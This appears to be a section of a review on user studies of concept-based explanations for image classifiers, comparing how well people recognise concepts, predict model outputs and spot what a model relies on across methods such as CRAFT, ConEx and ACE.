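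Later studies set harder tasks, but they measured different abilities: recognising a concept, predicting the model's output or noticing that an explanation is wrong. A reader who can do one of these can't necessarily do the others.

### Recognising a concept

Discovered concepts are usually shown to people as unnamed groups of image crops. To test whether CRAFT's groups make sense to people, Fel and colleagues showed 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople five crops at a time and asked them to find the one that came from a different concept of the same class. Experts succeeded 70.2% of the time and laypeople 61.1%, compared with 20% for guessing. With the narrower concepts that CRAFT produces by splitting a concept, experts succeeded 74.8% of the time and laypeople 67.0%, but only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant.

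In a second task, people saw a crop that belonged to both a broad concept and a narrower one, and chose the narrower one as the better fit about 75% of the time. This is weaker evidence because a narrower group has less variety, so a crop that belongs to both groups will usually resemble the narrower one more.

*ConEx* also tested whether people describe the same concept in similar words and different concepts in different words. Its 58 participants compared concepts from ConEx, ACE and MCD for five ImageNet classes. They saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose up to three matching groups of sample crops from five candidates, or none. They also said which groups they recognised and described those in one or two words. The researchers compared the descriptions using word vectors, which are similar for words used in similar contexts.

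| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people recognised | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The two similarity columns have to be read together, because people who wrote "dog" for everything would agree perfectly without telling any concepts apart. The difference between the columns is 0.24 for ConEx, 0.07 for ACE and 0.08 for MCD. MCD's results also show that people who recognise something in a group of crops can't always match it to a highlighted part of an image.

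ConEx had an advantage in this test because its concepts start as phrases such as "floppy ears", which GPT-4o writes for each class. A segmentation model then finds matching parts of images. ACE and MCD start from the network's activations, so their concepts may not have short names. The participants also gave ConEx's concepts an average of 8.3 out of 10 for clarity and 8.5 for how well they fitted the class, but didn't rate the other methods on these scales. None of these tasks involved the network's behaviour, so they measure whether explanations are understandable, not whether they are faithful.

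Even when concepts have names, the reader still has to find them in the photo. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Three groups saw photos of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked which ones were present. They then used formulas based on those concepts to guess which of four classes the model had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photos for each class instead of concepts. The group with 32 concepts had 50 people, and the others had 25 each.

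| Explanation | Share of present concepts that people found | Median time per photo | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photos | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People found a smaller share of the concepts when the list was longer. Length may not be the only reason, because a list of 32 also included concepts that are easy to overlook or hard to interpret, such as "awning", "pedestal" and "trade name". The measure also doesn't count wrong selections against people, so someone who ticked every box would have scored 100%.

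### Predicting the model's output

The formulas in this study worked like the sums in the section on combining scores, except that each concept was simply present or absent. In the example that Ramaswamy and colleagues gave their participants, the score for "golf course" starts at 3.71 and changes as follows for each concept in the photo:

| Grass | Sky | Person | Road | Wall | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
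| +2.61 | +1.85 | +1.03 | −0.87 | −1.75 | −1.94 |

For a photo with a building, sky, a person and a road, the "golf course" score is 3.71 − 1.94 + 1.85 + 1.03 − 0.87 = 3.78. The first term is a constant, so the four concepts together add only 0.07. The "street" score is 5.83, so "street" is the better guess. A reader who mistook a hedge for grass would calculate a "golf course" score of 6.39, which would put "golf course" ahead unless grass also raised the "street" score.

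The website added up the numbers as people ticked the boxes. For the accuracy figures in the table, the researchers counted the class with the highest sum as the participant's prediction. They also used only photos for which the correct ticks led to the model's actual prediction. Someone who ticked every box correctly would therefore have predicted the model's output correctly every time, even without understanding the model. All the errors came from misjudging what was in the photo.

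With four classes, guessing would be right 25% of the time, so both kinds of explanation helped. Accuracy was 64.8% with eight concepts and 60.0% with example photos, but this difference could easily be due to chance, given groups of 25 and standard deviations of 24 and 30 percentage points. Looking at examples was also faster.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then asked people how many concepts they would prefer in an explanation, and showed them how often explanations of each length matched the model's predictions. Sixteen was the most popular choice (33%), followed by 8 (28%) and 32 (21%). Only 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend using fewer than 32 concepts.

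Longer explanations matched the model more often, but the first part of the study couldn't show this benefit because it left out every photo where the explanation and the model gave different answers. Its finding that lists longer than eight took more time without improving predictions therefore doesn't establish eight as the best length. That also depends on how much less accurate a shorter explanation is.

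For CRAFT's main human experiment, Fel and colleagues used an existing benchmark in which participants study some images along with a model's predictions and explanations, then predict the model's output for new images. Its three tasks involve a husky-or-wolf classifier with a bias to discover, a classifier of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and a classifier that confuses kit foxes with red foxes. The percentages below are averages over three sessions.

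| Task | No explanation | Best heatmap method | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 82.5% | 71.0% | 94.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% | 78.6% | 86.1% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 52.2% |

The result for huskies and wolves is the best evidence in these studies that concept explanations can help people learn something about a model. CRAFT's concepts raised people's accuracy to 84.8% even without the maps of where each concept appears. For leaves, CRAFT was only about one percentage point better than the best heatmap. For foxes, people who had studied CRAFT's explanations did little better than guessing, and worse than people who had seen no explanation.

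The benchmark's 1,150 participants took part in the original study, which compared heatmap methods, so they aren't CRAFT's sample. People can also predict a model's behavior well without knowing why it behaves that way, as in the example of grass and cows.

### Working out what the model uses

Auditors mostly want to know which properties a model relies on. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked people this about a network whose behaviour the researchers could check. The network classified computer-generated animals made of blocks as "Peeky" or "Stretchy". The position of the legs defined the two classes, but in the training data the classes also correlated with the animal's colour and the shape of its blocks. The researchers changed one property at a time and confirmed that these three shifted the network's output in a consistent direction,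 while background colour and posture did not.

They divided 240 participants into three groups and asked each person whether each of the five properties was relevant to the network. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task or copied and pasted their answers, they analysed 192 responses.

- People who saw discovered concepts, each shown as images with highlighted regions, were right about 32% of the time.
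- People who saw a plain grid of images, sorted by the network's output, were right 80.8% of the time.
- People who saw images gradually altered to change the output were right 84.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than the grid.

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the concepts misled people. About 81% of those who saw the concepts thought the background was relevant, but only 46% thought the legs were. Many had expected a relevant part to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal. Like heatmaps, the highlighting also couldn't separate an animal's colour from its shape.

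The five concepts shown to readers were the ones most correlated with the network's output, but those correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34. Readers might have answered better with a better set of concepts, so the result shows that this kind of explanation can fail badly, but not that all concept explanations do.

People may also see what a model uses and not realise that it is a problem. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, showed 59 people the decisions of a simulated AI that judged whether someone near a railway track was in danger. Five further images explained each decision. If the AI had used a feature, such as the person's distance from the track, all five images shared it with the original. If not, the feature varied. ("Precision" in the title means how closely these images match the original, not rule or label precision.)

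Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100, giving it an average of 60.1 when the distance stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied. This makes sense because distance matters for danger. Ratings did not differ significantly between the same background (55.0) and varied backgrounds (53.6), although an AI that relies on the background should get a lower rating because the background doesn't matter for danger. Only 5 of the 59 people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, even though participants had been told that images that are too similar may mean the AI will fail elsewhere. When the distance varied, people even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same.

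Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether the features in the images matter for danger, not whether the AI should use them. The rating scale may also have hidden some doubts. People rated how well the AI had done its job, so someone could notice the repeated background and still give a high rating for a correct decision.

An earlier experiment with 33 people, reported in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025), had a similar result. People rated the AI no higher when the images showed various actions on the tracks, a sensible generalisation, than when they all showed the same wrong action. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people did reject a flawed classifier after a warning, but they could see the shortcut named in the TCAV scores, whereas here they had to infer it from repeated scenery.

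### Noticing that an explanation is wrong

An explanation can be wrong about the image or about the model. Readers can see the mistake if it lists a white throat for a bird with a black one, but the photo doesn't show them that the network ignores grass when the explanation lists grass as contributing 2.61 to a score.

Some evidence suggests that people catch mistakes about the input. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied 705 people who classified either emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or photos of sparrows as one of two species. Some worked alone, some saw a model's prediction, and some also saw which of six concepts the model had detected. Some of those who saw the concepts could also change them and watch the prediction update. For everyone who saw predictions, two of the ten were wrong.

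In the email study, people who could change concepts did so mainly when the model had detected them wrongly. When the model's prediction was wrong, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them still classified 68% of the emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction. But across all emails, showing the concepts made no significant difference (83% compared with 81%). From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts improve decisions only when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use the controls.

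We lack evidence that people notice when an explanation is wrong about the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues removed the photos where the explanation and the model disagreed, and the studies of CRAFT and ConEx didn't ask participants to look for false explanations. Other studies have shown participants explanations that were deliberately misleading, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that these studies measured how accurate people and AI were together, not how well people understood the model. A drop in accuracy could mean that people believed the false explanation or that they stopped trusting correct predictions.

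Researchers could use networks with a planted cue to test directly whether readers can tell a faithful score from a false one. Some readers would see the correct scores for the picture and the caption, and others would see the same scores swapped. If both groups were equally confident in their explanations, readers could not tell the difference by looking at the scores.
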